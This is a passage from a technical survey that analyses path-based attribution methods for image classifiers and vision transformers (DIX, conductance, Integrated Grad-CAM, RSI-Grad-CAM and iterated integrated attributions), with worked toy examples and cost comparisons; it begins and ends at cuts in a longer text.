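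For this, DIX adapts attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020. As *DEX-AR* (2026) describes it, rollout averages each block's attention matrices over the heads and adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, which carries each token past the attention step. It then rescales each row to sum to one and multiplies the matrices of all the blocks. The result shows how information could have spread between tokens, but it does not depend on the class being explained.

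Gradient rollout makes the result depend on the class. In the version that Barkan and colleagues give in their paper on iterated attributions, block $b$ contributes

$$A'_b = I + \mathbb{E}_h(A_b \circ G_b),$$

and the matrices of all $B$ blocks are multiplied together:

$$\mathrm{GR} = A'_1 \cdot A'_2 \cdots A'_B .$$

$A_b$ holds the block's attention matrices, $G_b$ holds the gradients of the class score with respect to them, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the mean over heads. The class token's row of the product, without its first entry, becomes a 14×14 map. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) applied a similar gradient-weighted rollout to a picture of food. The maps highlighted the rice for one class and the noodles for another.

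Take a transformer with two blocks, one head per block and only two tokens, the class token first and a single patch second. Suppose the attention matrices and gradients are

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.5\\ 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix},\quad G_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0.4\\ 0.5 & 0.25\end{pmatrix},\quad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.3 & 0.7\end{pmatrix},\quad G_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

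The second row of $G_2$ is zero because only the class token feeds the classification head after the last block. Multiplying elementwise and adding the identity gives

$$A'_1 A'_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1.1 & 0.2\\ 0.1 & 1.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.3 & 0.2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.43 & 0.42\\ 0.13 & 1.22\end{pmatrix},$$

so the patch scores 0.42. Of this, 0.2 comes from the class token's attention to the patch in block 1, another 0.2 from the same connection in block 2, and 0.02 from multiplying the two blocks' weighted matrices.

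However, the order of multiplication looks wrong. Each row of an attention matrix describes what one token draws from the others, so the last block's matrix must come first to trace the final class token back to the patches, as it does in DEX-AR and in Cui and Fan. In that order the patch scores 0.50, because the product of the weighted matrices now contributes 0.10. This includes 0.04 for information that the patch token keeps in block 1 and passes to the class token in block 2. The printed order, which may be only a slip in the notation, leaves out that route.

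In real transformers the order probably matters much less, because the products are tiny. Cui and Fan studied GAE, a close relative of gradient rollout that sets negative gradients to zero. They measured the gradient-weighted attention in ViT-Base on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Averaged over heads, its entries had a mean of about 0.00002, and only four of 2.3 billion reached 1. When they left out the products and added up the weighted matrices of all the blocks, a test that removed tokens in order of importance gave nearly identical results. Barkan and colleagues also note in the DIX paper that a sum performs comparably to the matrix product.

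Cui and Fan also object to the products in principle. If a network predicted a length in metres, each gradient-weighted entry would be a contribution in metres, and a product of two such entries would be an area, which can't meaningfully be added to a length. They illustrated the problem with a toy model of three tokens and three blocks. The products hardly affected the scores when the inputs were small, but outweighed all the other terms when the inputs were 10,000 times larger.

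If the sum accounts for nearly all of the result, gradient rollout credits a patch mainly when the class token attends to it directly. When information moves from one patch to a second before reaching the class token, the second patch gets most of the credit, even though rollout was meant to trace such indirect routes.

DIX scales the attention matrices of block $l$ from zero and uses gradient rollout as the integrand. For the scaled block, the main term at step $t$ is $tA \circ G(t)$, where $G(t)$ is the gradient at that step. The factor $t$ gives more weight to gradients near full attention, whereas Hao and colleagues weight all steps equally. The DIX paper's general formula also multiplies the integrand elementwise by $z - z'$. This multiplication cannot work as written for a transformer, because rollout has already produced a 14×14 grid and $z - z'$ is a stack of 197×197 matrices. The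 paper refers readers to its code for the exact implementation of gradient rollout.

### Choosing a hidden baseline

Barkan and colleagues justify zero as the attention baseline by noting that attention weights lie between 0 and 1. Hao and colleagues interpret it as no token attending to any other. But a matrix of zeros also stops each token from attending to itself. Softmax makes every row sum to one, whereas the rows on the path from zero to the actual matrix sum to $\alpha$, so the network never produces the matrices before the end of the path. The identity matrix would fit Hao and colleagues' description better, because each token would attend only to itself. The rows would also sum to one all along a straight path from the identity to the actual matrix.

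Cui and Fan reject IG on attention matrices altogether. The network computes both the attention weights and the value vectors they multiply from the same tokens, so they argue that one cannot vary the weights alone. The calculation is sound, because it holds the tokens fixed and treats the score as a function of the attention matrix alone. The objection is stronger against how people may interpret the map, which covers only the exchange of information between tokens in one block.

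In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan criticise the zero baseline for feature maps because there may be no image that produces it. They run a black image $x'$ through the early layers and use $h(x')$ instead. The attributions at any layer then sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the same total as for IG on the image, which makes maps from different layers easier to compare. However, the points between $h(x')$ and $h(x)$ are weighted averages of the two hidden states, and there may be no image that produces them.

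Cui and Fan judge such maps by the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output. This detects numerical errors but cannot show whether the attributions are in the right places, because a map that assigned the whole change to one corner cell would have a gap of zero.

In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) split each layer of BERT into its attention step and the small network that follows it, used IG to trace contributions through each part, and multiplied the results. They compared hidden baselines by how closely this product matched the contributions IG gave for the whole layer. The choice of attention baseline mattered most, while the small network's baseline had little effect.

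The attention baseline that worked best replaces every input token with a copy of the token whose output is being explained. The attention weights still sum to one, but the other tokens add no information, so the output is the same as if the token attended only to itself. This represents missing context without switching attention off. However, that token does not change along the path, so its own contribution is always zero. Suzuki and colleagues had to estimate that contribution separately, using either a zero baseline or the attention weights. Their comparison also measures only how well two IG calculations agree, and both could misrepresent what the model depends on.

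*BEE* (2024), short for baseline exploration-exploitation, searches over baselines instead of fixing one and adapts the map to the metric used to evaluate it. A high score on that metric is weaker evidence that the chosen baseline represents missing information, because the search selects baselines that score well.

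## The case for combining an input path with hidden layers

A method can interpolate the image, as IG does, and still assign the scores to a hidden layer. Like a hidden path, this avoids the noise from the early layers. It also requires no separate choice of hidden baseline, because the hidden layer starts from the activations that the black image produces. Along the path, the hidden layer passes only through states that the network produces from images. Joint interpolation also scales the hidden activations of each dimmed image.

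### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, split each pixel's IG attribution among the units of a hidden layer. The part of pixel $i$'s attribution that passes through hidden unit $j$, whose activation is $z_j$, is

$$\mathrm{Cond}_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

with both derivatives taken at the blend $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Imagine these numbers in a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each hidden unit. By the chain rule, each row adds up to that pixel's IG attribution. Each column adds up to the unit's total conductance, and the whole table adds up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Total conductance therefore satisfies completeness at any layer through which all the information from the image has to pass.

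The individual columns are also useful because they show which pixels matter through a given unit. In GoogLeNet, Dhamdhere and colleagues found one filter whose conductance highlighted glare and another whose conductance highlighted red regions, each across photographs of different classes.

Conductance deals with saturation inside the network as IG does at the pixels, by using gradients from the whole path. Internal influence also uses these gradients, but it ignores how much the unit changes, so it can give the wrong sign. For example, if a unit computes $-x$ and the network outputs that value unchanged, raising $x$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. The unit's conductance is $-1$, but its internal influence is $+1$.

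Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off GoogLeNet's filters in order of conductance, and the predicted label changed after an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters. Switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label for only 5 of 100 images. In a second test, they switched off single filters and compared the drop in the score with each measure. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.49 for internal influence, but 0.92 for gradient times activation, which needs no path. They argue that this test favours gradient times activation because switching off one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient. In a third test, they trained small classifiers on the filters that each measure ranked highest. With five filters, accuracy averaged 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation.

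They limited the tests that switched off filters to 100 images because their calculation of conductance scaled poorly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a cheaper formula by proving that total conductance is path IG on the hidden units. On the straight path, $x_i - x'_i$ is the rate $dx_i/d\alpha$ at which pixel $i$ changes. Putting this into the definition and moving the sum over pixels inside the integral gives

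$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\left(\sum_i \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\right)d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{dz_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

The second step uses the chain rule again, because the bracketed term is the rate at which unit $j$ changes as the photograph brightens. The result is the path IG formula with hidden units in place of pixels. The path is the curve $z(\alpha) = h(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ that the blended images trace through the hidden layer, whereas layer-wise IG follows a straight line.

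With $x^{(k)}$ for the $k$-th of $m$ blends, a computer can use the sum

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial z_j}\Big(z_j(x^{(k)}) - z_j(x^{(k-1)})\Big).$$

This needs gradients only as far back as the hidden layer, because the forward passes already supply the activations in the bracket.

Shrikumar and colleagues say that conductance inherits implementation invariance from IG. This can hold only in a weaker sense, if $h$ and $g$ each keep computing the same function. In the earlier example of a two-pixel network that copies its pixels in reverse order, the conductances of the two cells swap even though the network's output is unchanged.

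Their own experiment also shows that a path does not always help. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, they took the 10% of units in a layer that differed most from their values for a black image and reset them to those values. They then compared the resulting change in the score with the sum of the units' conductances. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance with ten steps and 255.3 for a single gradient multiplied by the change in activation. They caution that the two methods may differ more in networks where saturation is a bigger problem.

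### Integrated Grad-CAM

To turn conductance into an explanation map, one could add it up over the channels at each position and resize the resulting grid. Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Grad-CAM*, took a different approach and added an input path to Grad-CAM. Their formula is

$$M = \int_0^1 \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k(\alpha)\,\big[A^k(\alpha) - A^k(0)\big]\Big)\,d\alpha, \qquad w_k(\alpha) = \sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

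where $A^k(\alpha)$ is the activation map of channel $k$ for the blend at $\alpha$, and $(i,j)$ is a position in it. At each step this is a Grad-CAM map, except that the method subtracts the activations for the black image and skips the division by the number of positions. Integrated Grad-CAM is thus an average of Grad-CAM maps over dimmed copies of the photograph.

The test set was PASCAL VOC 2007, with 4,952 photographs and 20 classes. The researchers read out the maps at the last convolutional layer and used 50 steps, though any number from 20 to 200 gave similar results. They also tested Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that gives positions unequal weights. All figures are percentages, and only for the score drop is lower better:

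| Network | Test | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Share of the map's total on the object | 55.44 | 46.29 | 55.94 |
| VGG-16 | Share of top pixels on the object | 51.7 | 55.59 | 55.6 |
| VGG-16 | Score drop when only the top 15% of pixels remain | 49.47 | 60.63 | 47.96 |
| VGG-16 | Images whose score rises in that test | 31.08 | 23.89 | 31.47 |
| ResNet-50 | Share of the map's total on the object | 60.08 | 47.78 | 60.41 |
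| ResNet-50 | Share of top pixels on the object | 60.25 | 58.66 | 61.94 |
| ResNet-50 | Score drop when only the top 15% of pixels remain | 35.80 | 41.77 | 34.49 |
| ResNet-50 | Images whose score rises in that test | 36.58 | 32.15 | 36.84 |

Integrated Grad-CAM came first in every row, but its lead over Grad-CAM was mostly small. Scores on the two tests that measure the effect on the classifier improved by at most 1.5 points. Both methods use the same readout layer, so these gains are a fairly direct measure of how much an input path adds to Grad-CAM. The table does not include plain IG, so it cannot show whether reading out at a hidden layer works better than reading out at the pixels.

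Sattarzadeh and colleagues wanted to correct gradients that saturation had made too small, but this correction may not explain the gain in ResNet-50. ResNet-50 ends in the same way as ResNet101, so the gradient of the logit is the same for every dimmed photograph. If the score was a logit, the path changed the activation maps but not their weights.

### The Riemann-Stieltjes version

At each step, Integrated Grad-CAM multiplies the gradient by the whole change in activation since the baseline, whereas conductance multiplies it by the change during that step. For example, if a channel has a single cell and a constant gradient of 1, and its activation jumps from 0 to 2 along the path, its conductance is 2 wherever the jump happens. Integrated Grad-CAM gives it 1.8 if the jump comes at $\alpha = 0.1$ but only 0.2 if it comes at $\alpha = 0.9$. Integrated Grad-CAM therefore gives little weight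 to a feature that the network detects only when the photograph is near full brightness, even if that feature raises the score as much as one detected earlier.

Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022), in *RSI-Grad-CAM*, use the change during each step. The name refers to the Riemann-Stieltjes integral, which adds up a quantity over the changes in some function, in this case the activation, instead of over equal steps of $\alpha$. The weight of a channel with $Z$ positions is

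$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,dA^k_{ij}(\alpha),$$

which is the average conductance of its units. The map is $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k w_k A^k\big)$, where $A^k$ comes from the actual photograph.

Conductance already includes the size of the activation, so multiplying by $A^k$ counts it twice. Suppose we double a channel's activations and halve the weights that the next layer applies to them. The network still computes the same function, and its Grad-CAM and Integrated Grad-CAM maps don't change, but the channel's contribution to the RSI-Grad-CAM map doubles.

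Lucas and colleagues compared the three methods using VGG-19 and 12,525 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, each with one marked object filling less than half the frame. At the last block, RSI-Grad-CAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM when the researchers multiplied the photograph by the map and measured the effect on the score. RSI-Grad-CAM and Integrated Grad-CAM placed about the same share of their maps on the object. One block earlier, Integrated Grad-CAM got worse, and RSI-Grad-CAM clearly outperformed it.

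One possible reason is that Integrated Grad-CAM sums the gradients over all positions before multiplying by any activation, whereas RSI-Grad-CAM first multiplies each cell's gradient by the change in that cell. This should matter more in earlier layers, where gradients probably vary more across positions. But RSI-Grad-CAM also ignored units with negative activations, negative integrated gradients or falling activations. Lucas and colleagues gave Grad-CAM a similar filter but don't mention one for Integrated Grad-CAM, so the path may not account for the whole difference.

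Lucas and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM maps were sometimes almost black when the softmax score was close to 1, because the gradients nearly vanished. Both methods that use a path avoided this. They acknowledge that using the logit as the score would also help.

### Iterated Integrated Attributions

The methods above never alter the hidden activations themselves. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), the framework that Barkan and colleagues published in 2023, can interpolate the image and any set of hidden layers together. Number the image 0 and the hidden layers 1 to $L$. At layer $l$, the network computes its activations or attention matrices $u^l$ from the output of the layer before. IIA replaces them with

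$$v^l = r^l + (a_l)^{b_l}\,(u^l - r^l)$$

and passes $v^l$ on to the rest of the network. Here $r^l$ is the layer's baseline and $a_l$ runs from 0 to 1. The exponent $b_l$ is either 1 or 0. If it is 0, then $(a_l)^0 = 1$ and $v^l = u^l$, so the layer works as usual. The binary vector $\mathbf{b} = (b_0, \dots, b_L)$ thus selects the layers to interpolate.

The paths are nested because each $u^l$ depends on what happened in the layers before it. The explanation map at readout layer $l$ is

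$$m^l_{\mathbf b} = \int_0^1 \cdots \int_0^1 (u^l - r^l)\circ\left(\int_0^1 q^l\,da_l\right)\cdots da_0 ,$$

where $q^l$ is the integrand. To recover IG, set $\mathbf{b} = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$, read out at layer 0 and use the plain gradient as the integrand. Only the integral over $a_0$ remains, and the expression becomes the IG formula.

The double version, IIA2, interpolates the image and the last hidden layer. Let $z_\alpha = h(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be that layer's activations for a dimmed photograph, $r_\alpha$ their baseline, and $v = r_\alpha + \beta(z_\alpha - r_\alpha)$ the scaled activations. In a convolutional network, the integrand is the gradient multiplied by the activation:

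$$m = \int_0^1 (z_\alpha - r_\alpha)\circ\int_0^1 v\circ\frac{\partial g(v)}{\partial v}\,d\beta\,d\alpha .$$

In practice, IIA2 makes ten dimmed copies of the photograph and runs each up to the last hidden layer. It then makes ten scaled versions of each set of activations, sends all 100 through the classification head and averages the results. It turns the scores into a map the same way DIX does. For transformers, IIA uses the same zero baseline and gradient rollout as DIX.

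The inner integral is the formula for DIX with only the last layer, applied to a dimmed photograph. IIA2 therefore averages DIX maps over dimmed copies, just as Integrated Grad-CAM averages Grad-CAM maps. The hidden baseline changes between copies because IIA recomputes each channel's minimum for every copy. A related method, from *Stochastic Integrated Explanations for Vision Models* by Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, deliberately varies the hidden baseline by drawing it at random many times.

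Averaging maps in this way also changes what the attributions add up to. Even with the plain gradient as the integrand, completeness along the inner path would give a total of

$$\int_0^1 \big[F(x' + \alpha(x - x')) - g(r_\alpha)\big]\,d\alpha ,$$

which is an average over dimmed photographs, whereas conductance adds up to $F(x) - F(x')$. The actual integrand moves the total further from any difference in scores. It also shares RSI-Grad-CAM's sensitivity to how a channel is scaled.

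In IIA2, Barkan and colleagues interpolate the image to study how much pixel features matter along the path, and the last layer because it combines information from all earlier layers. The triple version, IIA3, adds the penultimate layer. They expect that layer to help because it is close to the classification head and captures whole objects, whereas early layers mainly detect edges.

These reasons would be stronger if each interpolated layer also received scores. Both versions compute scores only at the last layer, so IIA2 doesn't score individual pixels. In ResNet101, IIA3 scales the penultimate layer's 14×14 grid but still produces a 7×7 map, while DIX with several layers keeps the finer grid's detail.

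Joint interpolation also loses an advantage of conductance, where every hidden state on the path comes from an image. Scaling the activations of a dimmed photograph can produce states that no image would produce, so IIA is open to the objections against both unnatural images and unnatural activations. The case for IIA therefore has to rest mainly on how well its maps perform.

The inner path may be unnecessary in ResNet101. The logit's gradient $c$ is constant at the last layer, so the inner calculation reduces to $\tfrac12\,c\circ(z_\alpha^2 - r_\alpha^2)$, with the squares taken element by element. Applying this formula to ten dimmed photographs would give what IIA2 approximates with 100 interpolants.

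Choosing $\mathbf{b}$ is also difficult. Barkan and colleagues concentrated on double and triple integration because each additional layer doubles the number of possible combinations. *Self-guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (2026) makes a criticism of another method that also applies to IIA: selecting hidden layers takes knowledge of the architecture and may be difficult in vision transformers.

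### Computational cost

With $n$ steps per path, $M$ nested paths need $n^M$ interpolants. At ten steps per path, IIA2 needs 100 and IIA3 needs 1,000, whereas running three separate hidden paths, as Barkan and colleagues do in DIX, takes about 30. Doubling the steps to 20 would raise IIA3's total to 8,000. It is also hard to tell whether ten steps are enough, because the usual check on the total requires completeness, which the maps do not satisfy.

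The number of interpolants overstates the work, though, because the later paths branch off late in the network. With ten steps per path, the number of forward passes through each part of a convolutional network is:

| Part of the network | IG | IIA2 | IIA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to penultimate layer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Penultimate to last layer | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Classification head | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

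Suppose the step from the penultimate to the last layer takes a tenth of the compute of a full forward pass, and the head takes almost none. IIA3 then needs about as much compute as $10 \times 0.9 + 100 \times 0.1 = 19$ forward passes, compared with ten for IG. But IG has to backpropagate gradients to the pixels, while IIA only backpropagates them to the last hidden layer.

Barkan and colleagues go further and argue that the runtimes of Grad-CAM, IG and IIA are comparable on a powerful GPU, because it can process many interpolants in one batch. If $B$ interpolants fit in a batch, the time for IIA2 is roughly

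$$\frac{n}{B}\,c_h + \frac{n^2}{B}\,c_g ,$$

where $c_h$ is the time for a batch to reach the last hidden layer and $c_g$ the time to go through the head and back. Once $B$ is at least $n^2$, everything fits in a single batch at each stage, so the cost is at most that of one forward and one backward pass. This takes a batch size of 100 for IIA2 and 1,000 for IIA3. They add that IIA could even be faster than IG.

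The argument assumes that the GPU has enough memory. In a transformer with 197 tokens, 1,000 interpolants of one head's attention matrix contain about 39 million weights, and each layer has several heads. The argument also assumes that every batch takes the same time, although a large batch usually takes longer than a small one. It applies only to explaining one photograph at a time. With thousands of photographs, a method that needs less computation for each one could fill the same batches with other photographs, so total computation would matter again.

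Measured times suggest that batching greatly reduces the time added by extra steps but does not eliminate it. When Shrikumar and colleagues processed all the interpolants for an image in one batch, going from 10 steps to 100 less than doubled the total time, from 564 to 1,083 seconds, but their network was small. On ResNet-50, Integrated Grad-CAM with 20 steps took 54.8 milliseconds per image and Grad-CAM took 11.3. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on convolutional networks and vision transformers, IG took 0.48 seconds per explanation, compared with 21 to 40 milliseconds for gradient methods and relatives of Grad-CAM. Even if IIA matched IG's runtime, it could therefore be more than ten times slower than Grad-CAM.

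Transformers are another problem for this estimate because it assumes that gradients stop at the last interpolated layer. Gradient rollout combines the attention gradients of all the blocks, so if IIA uses it in full, each of the 100 or 1,000 interpolants needs a backward pass through the whole network.

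## Why two straight paths give different attributions

A network with two pixels and two hidden units is enough to make an input path and a hidden path disagree. Let the hidden units be

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - 1), \qquad h_2 = x_2,$$

and let the class score be their product, $F(x) = h_1 h_2$. The unit $h_2$ copies its pixel, while $h_1$ stays off until its pixel exceeds 1. For the image $(2, 1)$, both units equal 1 and so does the score. All baselines are zero. The black image $(0,0)$ sets both units to zero, so the two paths also start from the same hidden state.

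### A straight line of images bends inside the network

On the input path, the image at step $\alpha$ is $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. Until $\alpha = 1/2$, $h_1$ is zero and both attributions stay at zero. After that, the gradient is $\alpha$ for $x_1$ and $2\alpha - 1$ for $x_2$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_{1/2}^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 0.75, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_{1/2}^1 (2\alpha - 1)\,d\alpha = 0.25 .$$

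On the hidden path, the units' values at step $\beta$ are $(\beta, \beta)$. The gradient of the product with respect to each unit is $\beta$, so each unit gets an attribution of $\int_0^1 \beta\,d\beta = 0.5$.

The readout layer does not cause this difference. Each hidden unit depends on just one pixel, so the units' conductances are also 0.75 and 0.25.

The attributions differ because the two paths take different routes through the hidden layer. As the image brightens, the hidden state moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 0.5)$ while $h_1$ is still off, and then in a straight line to $(1, 1)$. Since $h_2$ is already at 0.5 when $h_1$ begins to rise, each small increase in $h_1$ adds a lot to the product. On the hidden path, the two units rise together and receive equal attributions.

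The two attributions can also differ in any network $F(x) = g(h(x))$ if the curve $z(\alpha)$ in the conductance formula of Shrikumar and colleagues is not straight. If the curve and the hidden path both run from $z'$ to $z$, both attributions sum to $g(z) - g(z')$, so a completeness check cannot distinguish them.

If the early layers use only ReLUs, convolutions and other piecewise linear operations, the curve consists of straight pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives a way to find these pieces exactly. In a ReLU network the gradient is constant on each piece, so IG can be computed exactly with one gradient per piece.

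### How large the difference is

With two hidden units, Green's theorem gives the difference between the attributions. If the curve and the straight line do not cross, then

$$\big|\mathrm{Cond}_1 - \mathrm{IG}^{\text{hidden}}_1\big| = \left|\iint_A \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial z_1\,\partial z_2}\,dz_1\,dz_2\right| ,$$

where $A$ is the region between them. The mixed derivative measures how strongly the two units interact. For a product it is 1, and the region is a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(0, 0.5)$ and $(1,1)$. Its area is 0.25, which is the difference between 0.75 and 0.5.

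The paths therefore disagree only if the curve bends and the units interact. If $g$ is a sum of separate functions of single units, each unit's share depends only on where it starts and ends. For example, a ResNet101 logit is linear in the last activation grid, so conductance and layer-wise IG give identical maps there, provided the hidden baseline is the state that the baseline image produces. If two methods disagree at that grid, the cause must be the integrand, the baseline, the use of softmax or later processing.

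The curve can also turn back on itself. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), Lundstrom and colleagues note that hidden units need not move in only one direction as the image changes. This matters because the proofs that IG is unique rely on paths where every variable does.

To see what can go wrong, replace $h_1$ with a unit that responds only to medium brightness, $t = 1 - |x_1 - 1|$. Between the black image and $(2, 1)$, $t$ rises to 1 and falls back to 0, so the score $t\,h_2$ is zero at both ends. The conductance of $t$ is

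$$\int_0^{1/2} 2\alpha\,d\alpha - \int_{1/2}^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = -0.5,$$

and $h_2$ gets $+0.5$. Raising $t$ can never lower the score, and $t$ is off for both the baseline and the actual image, yet it gets a negative attribution. The hidden path gives both units zero, which seems more sensible.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives four sets of axioms, each of which only IG satisfies. These axioms cannot determine which path to use, because both paths apply IG, the input path to $F$ and the hidden path to $g$.

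### Changing the integrand and nesting the paths

In convolutional networks, Barkan and colleagues' DIX and IIA multiply the gradient by the activation. Each unit on the example's hidden path then gets $\int_0^1 \beta \cdot \beta\,d\beta = 1/3$, and the total falls to $2/3$.

The missing third is the average score along the hidden path. Write $G(\beta) = g(\beta z)$ for the score at step $\beta$. Adding activation times gradient over all units gives $\beta G'(\beta)$, and integrating by parts,

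$$\int_0^1 \beta\,G'(\beta)\,d\beta = G(1) - \int_0^1 G(\beta)\,d\beta .$$

Here $G(\beta) = \beta^2$, so the total is $1 - 1/3$. The formula gives the total for DIX only because DIX multiplies each unit's term by the distance that unit moves, which is 1 for both units.

Joint interpolation repeats the hidden calculation for every dimmed image. At step $\alpha$ the units are $p = \max(0, 2\alpha - 1)$ and $q = \alpha$, and the inner path scales them to $(\beta p, \beta q)$. (The hidden baseline is zero here because a channel with one cell would always equal its own minimum, and the baseline that IIA normally uses would make every score zero.) With plain gradients, each unit gets $pq/2$ from each dimmed image, and the average is

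$$\frac12\int_{1/2}^1 (2\alpha - 1)\,\alpha\,d\alpha = \frac{5}{48} .$$

The total, $5/24$, is the average score of the dimmed images, whereas the score of the actual image is 1.

If we multiply the gradient by the activation, a dimmed image contributes $p^2q/3$ to $h_1$ and $pq^2/3$ to $h_2$. The averages are $7/144$ (about 0.049) and $17/288$ (about 0.059), so $h_2$ ranks above $h_1$, the reverse of the input path's ranking. Multiplying by the activation gives more weight to units that are already large in dim images, and $h_2$ is larger than $h_1$ at every step before the last. The plain gradient with an input path gives $h_1$ more credit because $h_1$ rises late, when $h_2$ can multiply its effect.

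To find out which change reverses the ranking, we can interpolate only the image and keep the hidden readout and the activation factor. The scores are then $7/48$ and $17/96$, three times those from joint interpolation. The inner path divides both scores by three, so it does not reverse the ranking.

| Path | Readout | Integrand | $x_1$ or $h_1$ | $x_2$ or $h_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
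| Images | Pixels | Gradient | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Images | Hidden units (conductance) | Gradient | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Hidden | Hidden units | Gradient | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Hidden | Hidden units | Gradient × activation | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Images | Hidden units | Gradient × activation | 7/48 | 17/96 | 31/96 |
| Both | Hidden units | Gradient | 5/48 | 5/48 | 5/24 |
| Both | Hidden units | Gradient × activation | 7/144 | 17/288 | 31/288 |

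The inner path has so little effect because the product is homogeneous, meaning that scaling all its inputs by $\beta$ scales the output by a fixed power $\beta^k$. The gradient of every unit therefore scales by the same factor, $\beta^{k-1}$, so a path starting from zero only multiplies the whole map by a constant. For the product, $k = 2$, and the constant is $1/2$ with plain gradients and $1/3$ with the activation factor. The inner path can change the ranking only if the upper layers are not homogeneous or the hidden baseline is not zero.

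### When the paths agree

Suppose the early layers are affine, so that $h(x) = Wx + c$, and the hidden baseline is $z' = h(x')$. Then

$$h\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = Wx' + c + \alpha W(x - x') = z' + \alpha(z - z') .$$

Dimming the image and scaling the hidden layer produce the same hidden states, so conductance and layer-wise IG are equal. This holds in a network with ReLUs if no ReLU below the chosen layer switches on or off along the line of images. The baselines must also match, because with a non-zero $c$ a black image does not produce a hidden state of zero, and a path starting from zero would give different scores.

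In a vision transformer, the layer that turns patches into tokens is affine, and each token depends only on its own patch. If we start the path at the tokens of a black image and add up the scores within each token, we get the sum of the ordinary IG scores of the patch's pixels. The total score for each patch can therefore change only if we move the path to a later layer.

ReLU networks without bias terms also make the paths agree, as long as all baselines are zero. A bias is a constant that a layer adds, like the $-1$ in $h_1$. Without biases, multiplying an image by $\alpha$ multiplies every hidden activation and the logit by $\alpha$ too. Differentiating $F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$ with respect to $x_i$ gives

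$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x) .$$

The gradient is the same along the whole path, so computing it once, at the actual image, is enough. The same argument applied to $g$ gives hidden unit $j$ the score $z_j\,\partial g/\partial z_j$ on either path, which is its activation times the gradient. DIX would give $\tfrac12 z_j^2\,\partial g/\partial z_j$, because it also multiplies by the distance the unit moves.

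Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove the general version for an input path in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. If $F(\alpha x) = \alpha^k F(x)$, then IG with a zero baseline equals input times gradient, divided by $k$. Removing the $-1$ from the example gives $F = x_1x_2$, with $k = 2$. The score of $(2, 1)$ is then 2, and both paths split it equally.

Hesse and colleagues also trained image classifiers with and without biases. With biases, IG differed from a single gradient times the input by an average of 79% in AlexNet, 98% in VGG16 and 94% in a version of ResNet-50. Without biases, the differences were 1.2%, 0.4% and 0.0%, which they attribute to error in approximating the integral. Removing the biases lowered top-5 accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. They did not compare input paths with hidden paths, but their results show that ordinary convolutional networks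 are far from the special case in which agreement is guaranteed. Vision transformers fall outside that case even without biases, because multiplying the inputs to a softmax by a constant does not multiply its outputs by the same constant.

### Hidden states that no image produces

In the example, every state on the hidden path has an image that produces it. The midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$ comes from the image $(1.5, 0.5)$, which is not a dimmed copy of $(2, 1)$. In larger layers, more units depend on the same pixels, and this restricts which combinations of activations can occur.

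If we add a third unit, $h_3 = x_1$, the actual image produces $(1, 1, 2)$, and the midpoint of the hidden path is $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. But $h_3 = 1$ means that the first pixel is 1, which makes $h_1$ 0 instead of 0.5, so no image at all can produce this midpoint.

Such states are harmless if the upper layers treat them like real ones. To see how they can distort an explanation, add this term to the score:

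$$T = \max\big(0,\; h_1 - \max(0, h_3 - 1) - 0.1\big) .$$

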